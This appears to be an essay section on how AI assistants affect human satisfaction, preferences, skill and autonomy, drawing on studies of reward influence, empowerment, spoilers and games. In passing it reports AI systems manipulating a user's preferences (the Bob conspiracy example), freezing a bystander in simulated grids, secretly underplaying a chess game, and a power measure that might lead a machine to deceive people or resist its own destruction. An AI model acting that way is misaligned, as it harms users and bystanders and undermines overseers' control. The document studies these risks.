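Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked what use such a baseline could be. They simulated simple agents that learn by trial and error to find food on a grid. Food is worth 1 point, poison takes 1 away and most other squares are worth nothing. The researchers judged each agent by these points, but let it learn from a different reward:

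$$w_1 r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here r is the number of points just received, Q is the agent's current estimate of what the action is worth, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The second term stands for habituation and the third for comparison. The researchers varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also varied the aspiration level, the size of the grid and whether the food stayed in one place. The table gives the average points that the best agent of each type earned on a small grid.

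| What the agent learned from | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Habituation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparing points with an aspiration level helped because it made agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square counts as −0.9, so the agent soon prefers squares it hasn't tried. For an agent that learns from points alone, an empty square counts as zero, so it returns there as readily as it goes anywhere else. When the food moved, agents with high expectations immediately registered a shortfall and left to look for it, while agents that learned from points alone stayed at the old spot for a long time.

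The same features also did harm. In one version, each meal sent the agent back to its starting place. Agents that compared but did not habituate came to dislike that place so much that they avoided the food. Adding habituation fixed this, because an agent that expects little of a bad place is less disappointed by it. When agents chose among ten almost equally good options, comparison left them dissatisfied without earning them more. In a task where the options kept changing, the best agents raised their aspirations at every step. They earned 34,609 points, while agents that ignored aspirations earned 32,220, but they felt worse over time.

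An agent can also be content while failing to reach its goal. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square feels like +0.1, and the agent will most likely never find the food. Similarly, a helper that lowered people's aspirations to please them could leave them content but badly off.

These results come from simulations in which Dubey and colleagues assume that an agent's happiness is the reward it learns from. Their agents explore crudely. In the simplest choice task, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty earned 4,876 points without an aspiration level, more than the 4,796 of the best comparing agent. Dissatisfaction may therefore be useful mainly to learners that lack a better way to decide what to try next. But if human satisfaction works even partly as a signal to keep looking, high satisfaction is weak evidence that a person is doing well, and a system shouldn't treat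 maximizing it as the goal.

### Rewards that a system can change

A person's baseline is one of many things a system can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state along with the rest of the world.

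Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before he is converted, Bob rates a showing at −100, but afterwards he rates each further showing at +100. Three showings are therefore worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that scores each moment by how Bob feels at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

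Making the system short-sighted would not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it brings an immediate reward. Clickbait raises a user's interest now and lowers their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general, and they compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

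| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is allowed if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even if the person comes to hate the result |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop better preferences, and may still influence them badly |
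| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
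| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Optimizing the initial reward can push a person toward a life they no longer want, even though a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet but finds that he dislikes the life. The system keeps encouraging him anyway, because his original self would have wanted it to.

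Existing methods resemble the first two rows. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use something like real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Pure adaptation is an easier case than Bob or Derek. In the baseline model, a supply of 10 scores 10 points higher than a supply of 0, whatever the person's baseline. Every possible version of the person prefers more, and they differ only in how pleased they are with a given supply. A designer can therefore pick any baseline, keep it fixed and score supplies against it. The system then gains nothing by lowering expectations, and the supply of clean water keeps its full score long after people have stopped noticing it.

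The same fix doesn't work for treats such as strawberries. Measured against a fixed baseline, having strawberries every day scores best, because the calculation leaves out the contrast that made them special. The constrained objective doesn't help either. Taken literally, it forbids the system to change the person's baseline, and any new supply of strawberries changes it, so the person would get none. For a treat, the designer has to count the pleasure people actually feel and find another way to protect against false expectations.

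Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose protections of this kind. They object that the ParetoUD objective would often recommend doing nothing, and they argue that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. They would therefore limit how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from a reference course, such as the one those preferences would follow with minimal intervention or, in education, with a human tutor. They also require that the system not make the beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate on average.

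In the baseline model, a limit on influence caps what the system can gain by lowering someone's baseline. The gain is twice the reduction, so a system that may lower the baseline by at most 3 points in total can gain at most 6. The rule about beliefs forbids the shopping assistant's ten-day estimate, which is false. It doesn't forbid a system from repeatedly reminding people, truthfully, how much worse things could be. Such reminders might be kind to someone who has asked for help with feeling grateful, but they might also discourage an underpaid worker from complaining. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the limits or the reference course, so their proposal is more a list of decisions for designers than a finished method.

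### What suspense is

In the baseline model, a pleasant gap between expectation and outcome closes as the person gets used to things. A story or a match keeps opening new gaps, and it can do so without anyone holding a false belief. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, define both pleasures in terms of an audience's beliefs. A moment is suspenseful if the audience's belief about the outcome is about to change a lot, and surprising if it has just changed a lot. Write μ for the probability that the audience gives to one of two outcomes. In the simplest version, suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief, and surprise is the distance between the last belief and the present one:

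$$\text{suspense}_t = \sqrt{E\left[(\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t)^2\right]}, \qquad \text{surprise}_t = |\mu_t - \mu_{t-1}|$$

Ely and colleagues add up the changes in the probabilities of both outcomes, which multiplies every figure here by √2 and leaves the comparisons the same.

Take a best-of-three match between equal players, Ana and Ben.

| Game | Belief that Ana will win the match | Belief after the game | Suspense | Chance that they play it |
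|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second, if Ana leads | 0.75 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second, if Ben leads | 0.25 | 0.5 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Expected suspense over the match is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If someone announces the result at the start, the belief jumps from 0.5 to 1 or 0 in one step. That moment has a suspense of 0.5, and the match that follows has none. Announcing the result without warning removes even that 0.5, because the listener didn't know that news was coming.

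Spreading the news out helps because the total uncertainty is fixed. The variances of the belief changes add up to 0.25 on average, and a storyteller can only decide how to divide that total. One big step gives √0.25 = 0.5. Three equal steps would give 3 × √(0.25/3) ≈ 0.87, the most three steps can give, so an ordinary best-of-three match already comes fairly close.

Lengthening a contest can make it less exciting, because the better team becomes more certain to win. Ely and colleagues calculate that the most suspenseful series has 23 games if one team wins 60 per cent of games, five if it wins 70 per cent, and one if it wins 90 per cent.

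None of this requires misleading anyone. The audience in the model is rational, so its beliefs have to be right on average. If readers are 90 per cent sure that the butler did it, the butler must be guilty in nine such novels out of ten. Any one book would be more exciting if the last page revealed that the maid did it, but readers who expect such a twist stop believing the clues, and their beliefs no longer change until the end. To keep its readers' trust, a publisher has to print some books in which the obvious suspect is guilty. An AI system that writes stories to order and learns from each reader's excitement would have the same incentive to add a twist every time, and would have to let some stories end predictably.

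### What experiments show about spoilers and waiting

The definitions predict behaviour fairly well in games and sport. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) describes an experiment based on blackjack in which the researchers could vary how suspense developed, and the players' responses supported the definition of suspense. In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) analysed television audiences for English Premier League football across nearly 50,000 minutes of play. Suspense and surprise partly explained how many people were watching, as did what the researchers call shock, the distance between the current odds and the odds before the match.

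The television evidence is particularly useful because viewers could switch channels and weren't trying to please an experimenter, but it only covers people who had already chosen to watch football. Results from laboratory experiments with lotteries are more mixed. Many people like to learn the result gradually, but the same person may prefer gradual news about one gamble and immediate news about another. Ely and colleagues' definitions can't explain a preference that reverses like this.

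The evidence on stories is disputed. In the model, spoilers are as bad as any way of revealing information can be, because they leave the least possible suspense and surprise. The psychologists Christenfeld and Leavitt claimed in 2011 that readers prefer spoiled stories. Ely and colleagues reply that this preference appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text of the story. Readers who receive an announced spoiler may guess what the researchers hope to hear and answer accordingly.

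That criticism is fair, but it doesn't support the prediction, because failing to find that people like spoilers is different from finding that spoilers do harm. The model covers only what readers gain from uncertainty about the outcome. A good novel has other pleasures, and some of them may grow when the reader knows where the plot is going, which would fit with people rereading favourite mysteries. The loss from a spoiler is probably greatest when the outcome is the main attraction, as with a recorded cup final, and smallest when it is one of many. People also differ, so an assistant would do better to ask its user about spoilers than to rely on an average.

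### How an assistant can keep a result to itself

An assistant may know how a recorded match ended, or be able to work out the murderer in a novel from the first hundred pages. Even an uncertain forecast takes away some suspense. If a truthful prediction raises a viewer's confidence that one side won from 50 to 90 per cent, the suspense of the final announcement falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Silence doesn't make the viewer's beliefs less accurate, so it is compatible with Kanwal and Tran's rule about beliefs. The assistant can be open about withholding the result. If the viewer asks whether it knows who won, it can say that it does and offer to tell them, but it must not say that it has no idea or that either side could still win.

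Keeping a result secret is harder than it looks, because a helpful remark can give it away. Suppose a viewer's team is losing so badly that only one team in ten would recover to win, and the viewer asks whether to keep watching. If the assistant says yes whenever there is a recovery, and also in 20 per cent of the other matches, then a yes tells the viewer that the chance of a win is about 36 per cent rather than 10. Refusing to answer gives away just as much if the assistant refuses only when something exciting is about to happen. The assistant should therefore give the same reply whatever the result, or follow a rule that the viewer set beforehand, such as "tell me to stop if the match is dull, even if that gives it away".

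The case for silence applies only to information that people want for its own sake. Someone may need the result to decide whether to bet on the match, or whether to stay up until two in the morning for it when they have an exam the next day. Ely and colleagues also note that people don't want entertainment when the stakes are very high, such as when they are waiting to hear how an operation went. An assistant that withheld the surgeon's report to prolong the suspense would be cruel, even if the news turned out to be good.

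A viewer may also ask on Friday not to be told the score, then beg for it on Saturday. This is a small case of the conflict between earlier and later preferences, which none of the eight objectives resolves. The stakes are low and the viewer is entitled to the information, so the assistant can remind them once of Friday's request and then tell them. The reminder is justified because telling them can't be undone, but that isn't a reason to refuse.

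Any result the assistant withholds to preserve suspense must also be real. A chess program that secretly plays worse to keep a game close creates suspense too, but it does so by misleading its opponent about the contest.

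## How to decide when to help, and how to test the result

An assistant that knows how a match ended only has to decide whether to reveal the result, but most requests give it more options. Suppose someone shares a logic puzzle and says they are stuck. The assistant could solve the puzzle, give a hint, teach a method for that type of puzzle, wait while the person keeps trying, or ask what kind of help they want. A magazine editor who has lost the answer key needs the solution. A commuter with forty minutes to fill wants a hint at most, and might prefer no help until they ask. Teaching makes most sense for someone who will face many more such puzzles.

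### When asking is worth the interruption

Suppose for simplicity that the assistant can only solve the puzzle, give a hint or ask what the user wants, and that every user wants either just the answer or the satisfaction of finding it. The assistant loses 1 point for asking because it interrupts the user, but the reply lets it choose the better of solving and hinting.

| | User wants only the result | User wants to solve it |
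|---|---|---|
| Solve it | 10 | −5 |
| Give a hint | 4 | 8 |
| Ask, then do what suits the user | 9 | 7 |

If p is the chance that the user wants only the result, the expected values are

$$\text{solve: } 15p - 5 \qquad \text{hint: } 8 - 4p \qquad \text{ask: } 7 + 2p$$

Asking is better than hinting when p is above 1/6 (about 0.17), and better than solving when p is below 12/13 (about 0.92). Even an assistant that is 90 per cent sure the user just wants the answer should therefore ask. Solving the puzzle for someone who wanted to solve it themselves loses 13 points, compared with 6 for hinting to someone who wanted the result.

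If asking subtracts c points instead of 1, the assistant should ask when p is between c/6 and 1 − c/13. If c is above about 4.1, it should never ask, and should solve the puzzle if p is above 0.68 and hint otherwise. If it asks once at the start of a ten-puzzle project and the answer covers every puzzle, asking subtracts only 0.1 points per puzzle and is worthwhile for any p between about 0.02 and 0.99. For trivial requests, the interruption matters more than the mistake. If all the payoffs were a tenth as large and asking still subtracted 1 point, the assistant should never ask, which is probably right for someone who wants a synonym.

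The values in the table assume that the exchange ends with the hint, but a user who wanted the solution can say so after getting a hint. If that raises the value of starting with a hint from 4 to 8 for such a user, a hint is worth 8 to every user, and asking is better only when p is above 0.5. A user who starts with a hint can still get the solution later, but a user who has read the solution can't go back to working from a hint.

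The calculation also assumes that users won't regret their answers. Some will say "just do it" because it is late, and wish the next day that they hadn't. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who would rather have solved the puzzle say this, and the assistant acts on every answer it gets. Asking is then worthwhile only if p is between about 0.49 and 0.89. If more than about 76 per cent of those people say it, asking is never worthwhile.

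An assistant could allow for this by discounting what people say. If p is 0.3 and 30 per cent of would-be solvers answer for convenience, someone who says "just do it" really wants only the result with a probability of 0.59. That is below 0.68, so by the arithmetic the assistant should still give a hint. But then asking was pointless, and a user who meant what they said has good reason to be annoyed. It is better to ask when convenience matters less. On the first day of a course, for example, a student is not yet facing a deadline, so the assistant can ask how they want help with the exercises and follow that instruction until they change it.

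The assistant also needs a starting value for p. Surveys can supply a rough one for each area of life, since Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were more willing to hand over travel planning than emotional support. The assistant should then change this estimate substantially based on what the user says.

People sometimes give an order by mistake, which is another reason to check. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate how many times a machine should ask for confirmation before irreversibly carrying out an order. In their model, people have a fixed chance of making a mistake at each step, and each step of delay slightly reduces the value of reaching the goal. If the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent and each step of delay reduces that value by 1 per cent, the machine should ask for one confirmation. As mistakes become more frequent,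 the best number of confirmations first rises and then falls, because people also make mistakes when they confirm.

### Helping without guessing what the person wants

Some researchers try to avoid estimating what a person wants. Their assistants instead increase the person's ability to affect the world, whatever the person turns out to want. The usual measure is empowerment, the most information that a person's actions can carry about the state of the world a few steps later:

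$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state after T steps, and I is the mutual information between A and S_T. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight squares on a grid has 3 bits. An assistant that moves a block and opens up eight more squares raises that to 4 bits. If the same thing happens whatever the person does, their empowerment is zero.

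*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, so that the person still does the walking, or carry the person to the other end. The paper's method favours clearing the path. It adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the assistant's other rewards, such as one for avoiding collisions.

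In one of their simulations, four blocks surround a person who cannot move them, and the assistant can move the blocks but does not know where the person wants to go. An assistant that guessed between two possible goals, one of them correct, always succeeded, in an average of 2.57 steps. When the true goal was not among its candidates, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time. It sometimes put a block on the square the person was heading for, and the person stood next to the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps on average.

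Du and colleagues also tested a simplified version with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two computer copilots. With the copilot trained to keep the craft controllable, they landed successfully 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent with the other. They also rated that copilot higher for control, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

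The copilot failed when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight. It overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because the craft could still go almost anywhere until it landed. People often want to use up their options, as a pilot does by landing. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that maximized the parents' options would have discouraged them from having the child.

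Myers and colleagues use effective empowerment, a version of the measure that is easier to compute. It measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how they actually behave, rather than the most they could influence it. They prove that, if people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and the assistant looks far enough ahead, higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for people's average reward. They tested their assistant only with simulated people. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated player scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the player's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

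Language models can learn a similar restraint. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write only what is obvious and leave the decisions to the programmer. A language model estimates the probability of each stretch of code, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.77, and adding the fourth would lower it to 0.31, so the assistant stops after three.

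Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's. But the trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long, so some people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. People may also want to do some predictable work themselves. For example, a beginner practising loops may want to write the same lines that an experienced programmer would be glad to skip.

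Empowerment does not protect earned goods by itself. A helicopter that comes whenever a climber presses a button increases what the climber can bring about, so it raises measured empowerment. Like any state-based reward, empowerment does not depend on the route taken unless the state includes a record of it. It is still useful because it gives an assistant a reason not to fly the climber up unasked. But what the climber should do once the button is there depends on what the climber wants.

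### When helping one person shuts out another

An assistant that gives its user more control can also take control from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small simulated grids full of boxes. They generated 400 layouts at random and trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did.

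| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96 per cent is the most worrying figure. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The empowering assistant had less reason to do so, because it assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options. In other layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never let them out. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed them by accident, so this neglect counts as disempowerment in the comparison, though not everyone would call it harm.

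When the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52 per cent of the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, with no significant effect in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, so the assistant was partly shifting the loss from one person to the other. This problem differs from rivalry over status because the bystander only wants to get across the room and does not need to be ahead of anyone.

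Heitzig and Potham propose a formula for sharing power among many people. In a simple case it is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h}$$

where I_h is person h's power in bits, roughly the logarithm of the number of goals that they can reliably reach. Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total is 0.68, and it would still be slightly below 1 if the stronger person had 10. The assistant therefore gains more by helping whoever can do least. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested this in experiments, and they acknowledge some awkward consequences. A machine that maximizes such a measure might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them cooperate better, and it would probably try to prevent its own destruction.

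### What help does to people afterwards

The measures so far concern what people can do while they have the assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised trials of what happens when it is taken away. Participants first worked through a series of problems, and some had a chatbot that already had the solutions and gave them on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers reduced their pay.

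| | Fractions, first trial | Fractions, second trial | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved without help, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved without help, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Difference in standard deviations | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.42 |

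The second trial gives the most trustworthy figures for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but not weak participants in the AI group who had copied their answers. The second trial excluded people based on a test taken before the practice, and the effect on unaided performance was less than half as large.

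How people used the chatbot seems to matter a great deal. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in fractions.

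The paper interprets skipping as a loss of persistence and motivation. It suggests that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working unaided feels slow. Another explanation it gives is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can. Both are plausible, but participants were paid the same whatever they did and had just lost a tool without warning, so they may have skipped problems because they were irritated. The practice lasted a few minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over a year.

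Other evidence supports this, including the earlier finding that people felt less motivated by creative work they had made with AI. In a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it, and a version designed to guide them partly reduced the harm. None of these trials separated participants who wanted to learn or enjoy the work from those who just wanted to finish it, for whom losing some skill may be acceptable.

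People notice when a machine leaves them little to do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a game with an AI teammate, catching moving targets for a joint score. One of the five teammates ignored the human player and caught as much as it could. The other four followed rules that made them more considerate, such as keeping their distance or going for targets that the person was unlikely to chase. Each person tried two teammates and chose one. When the teammate that ignored them was one of the two, people chose it only 20 per cent of the time when targets were scarce and 23 per cent when they were plentiful.

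Stealing targets made a teammate less popular when targets were scarce. When targets were plentiful, there was no evidence that stealing mattered, but people still strongly preferred teammates whose scores were close to their own, so a dislike of stealing can't fully explain that preference. The scores themselves hardly affected the choice. People also minded a gap in scores less when they outscored the machine than when it outscored them.

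Considerate teammates did not have to lower a team's score. People chose one of them, called Omit, in 65 and 62 per cent of its pairings, and its teams scored almost as much as those with the selfish teammate, or slightly more. These results come from a game, though, and people play games for the sake of playing. Someone whose assistant is filling in a tax return is unlikely to want an equal share of the work.

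### What developers tell their models to do

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

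This rule is close to the test of later endorsement and has the same difficulty. The model has to use a few lines of text to predict what a person would think on reflection, while the person is asking for something now. The rule is also more useful for people who want to learn than for people who want to do something for its own sake. The commuter with the logic puzzle may not want to get better at logic puzzles.

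The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, came out in 2024 and includes an example about a maths tutor. The developer of a learning platform has told the model to give hints instead of full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should keep tutoring. It follows the developer's instruction, so it does not have to work out whether the student really wants to learn. In an ordinary chat, a student who asks the same question has no such protection against being given the full solution unless they ask for it.

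Study modes let students ask for guidance instead of answers. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google offer similar features. With the mode on, the model asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks whether the student has understood. In the earlier calculation, turning it on answers the assistant's question once for the whole session, before the student gets tired.

But the student can also switch a study mode off at any moment, including when the work gets hard. For this reason, the researchers who ran the persistence trials expect such features to help only a little, though they did not test one. A study mode also treats everyone who wants to do the work themselves as a student, but someone solving a crossword for fun doesn't want to be asked questions to check that they understood the clue.

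Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. The same must be true of other developers' models and the rules written for them, so somebody has to measure what the models do.

### How to test an assistant

An evaluator can start with pairs of requests that are the same except for what the user wants. In one version, a user needs the answer to a crossword clue because the parish magazine has lost its solutions. In the other, the user has been working on the same clue since breakfast and has almost got it. The assistant passes only if it gives the answer in the first version and holds it back in the second. With the payoffs from the start of this section and both kinds of user equally common, four assistants would score as follows.

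| Assistant | Right for users who want the result | Right for users who want to solve it | Right for both in a pair | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Always hints | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Judges each request correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.0 |

The average value is a poor measure by itself, because an assistant that always gives hints gets two-thirds of the maximum while ignoring the user. Scoring whole pairs removes that advantage. The evaluator should first show the requests to people and keep only the pairs in which most readers can tell what the user wants. The test would also benefit from a third version with no clue, in which the assistant should ask or start with a hint.

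Real users rarely explain themselves so clearly, so an assistant will often have to rely on their past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a good way to test what a model learns from such choices. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. A model could conclude that the patient values explanation or that the patient likes family doctors. To find out which it concluded, the tester has the model choose for the patient between a specialist who explains and a family doctor who doesn't.

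The benchmark does this with values such as justice and superficial features such as a formal style. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a value and a feature always go together, then predicts a choice that separates them. Across nine models released between 2024 and April 2025, the predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

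These models are old, so the method matters more than the score. The score is also hard to interpret, because both explanations fit the examples equally well and a model that chooses by style isn't making a logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed that people can recognise which option expresses which value, but they told those people the user's values first, so nobody knows how well people would do on the task the models were given.

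For earned goods, the value would be wanting to do the work oneself, and the superficial feature would be the subject. The assistant might see a user who takes hints on every chess puzzle and full answers on every spreadsheet. In the test, the user needs the solution to a chess puzzle for a club newsletter that goes out tonight, and is also trying to learn to build a household budget spreadsheet. An assistant that learned "hints for chess, answers for spreadsheets" will get both wrong. To make the test fairer, some of the examples should include a remark that gives the reason, such as "don't tell me, I want to see it myself", so that an assistant that still goes by subject has ignored evidence.

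To find out whether the help did people any good, the evaluator needs a randomised trial, because correct responses to written requests don't show this. The trial should ask people what they want from the task, then randomly assign them to different kinds of help. Those who want to learn should do similar problems without help a week or more later. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, as in the second fractions trial, each group needs about 400 people. A difference of 0.45 would need about 80. Randomising hints and direct answers separately would also show whether hints avoid the loss.

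If people want only the result, getting worse at the task without help should not count against the assistant unless they will need the skill when the assistant is unavailable. A nurse may be happy to let a machine calculate doses but still has to be able to calculate them during a power cut. Heitzig and Potham suggest making a system plan as if it might start acting at random, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

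Everyone in the trial should also be asked, some days later, whether they would choose the same help again. Immediate ratings are less useful because people tend to like an assistant that pleases them at the time. If users who said "just do it" repeatedly regret it, the evaluator can estimate how many answers are given for convenience and use that figure in the calculation instead of the invented 30 per cent. The trial should include other people affected by the help, such as classmates or colleagues who share a calendar, because the user may endorse help that excluded those people.

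The results can reveal failure in both directions.

| Evidence | The assistant takes over | The assistant withholds help |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | It gives full answers to people who said they wanted to work something out | It gives hints to people who have asked twice for the result |
| Users' messages | "I'd nearly got it" | False stories, such as claiming to be the teacher, to get an answer |
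| What users do next | They stop attempting things they used to enjoy | They leave in the middle of a task and use another tool |
| Later endorsement | They wish they had done it themselves | They say the lesson wasted their time |
| Unaided performance | It falls among people who wanted to learn | It rises among people who never wanted the skill |

An assistant can help too much and too little at once, by finishing poems that users want to write themselves and making the same users work through expense claims they want done for them. Its average amount of help might then look reasonable. The evaluator should therefore count the two kinds of failure separately and look for the users who suffer most from each.

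## How to supply difficulty on purpose without deceiving people

An assistant that gives a hint instead of an answer preserves a difficulty that was already there. If machines come to do nearly everything, many difficulties will disappear, and people who miss them will have to create them on purpose, as they already do when they play games.

### What makes something a game

In his 1978 dialogue *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, players aim at a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain or getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way to reach it, so climbers may not take a helicopter and golfers may not carry the ball. Players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

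In *Games and the Good*, which consists of separate essays by Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka explains the last part of the definition with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer uses inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

The definition also explains how a helper can get a player to the goal and still ruin the game. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), Suits argues that nobody can really win by breaking the rules, because winning means reaching the goal within them. A poker player who cheats to get the pot wants the money rather than a win. Similarly, if an assistant whispers moves to a chess player, the player can reach checkmate without having won.

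Suits then imagines a utopia in which people can instantly get anything they want, including a beautiful house or complete scientific understanding (New Statesman, 2019). Nobody there has to do anything as a means to something else. Suits argues that people would spend their lives playing games, and that playing games is therefore the highest good. Hurka thinks it is only one good among several.

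Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, found a contradiction in this. For Suits, a means is inefficient only if it uses more of a limited resource than necessary, but nothing in his utopia is limited. The rules of golf therefore can't impose inefficiency, so nobody there can play golf. Suits thought games create their own scarcity, as when a card game limits players to 52 cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that breaking the rules isn't winning, so the rules still don't exclude a more efficient way to win.

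They suggest adopting Hurka's definition, in which players accept the rules for the sake of the challenge. A hole-in-one is difficult no matter how many golf balls there are. This definition is also better for a designer, because a system that measured a game's obstacles by the time or money they waste could make the game slower and more expensive without making it more challenging.

### Why games are worth playing

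One of Hurka's two reasons why playing a good game is valuable is that difficult activities are good in themselves, a view he shares with Bradford. He illustrates this with a count in which each goal a person reaches is worth 1 point, plus 1 for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose a project has one final goal, two intermediate goals that lead to it, and two smaller goals that lead to each of those. The four smallest goals are worth 1 each, the intermediate goals 3 each and the final goal 7, for a total of 17, compared with 7 for seven unrelated goals.

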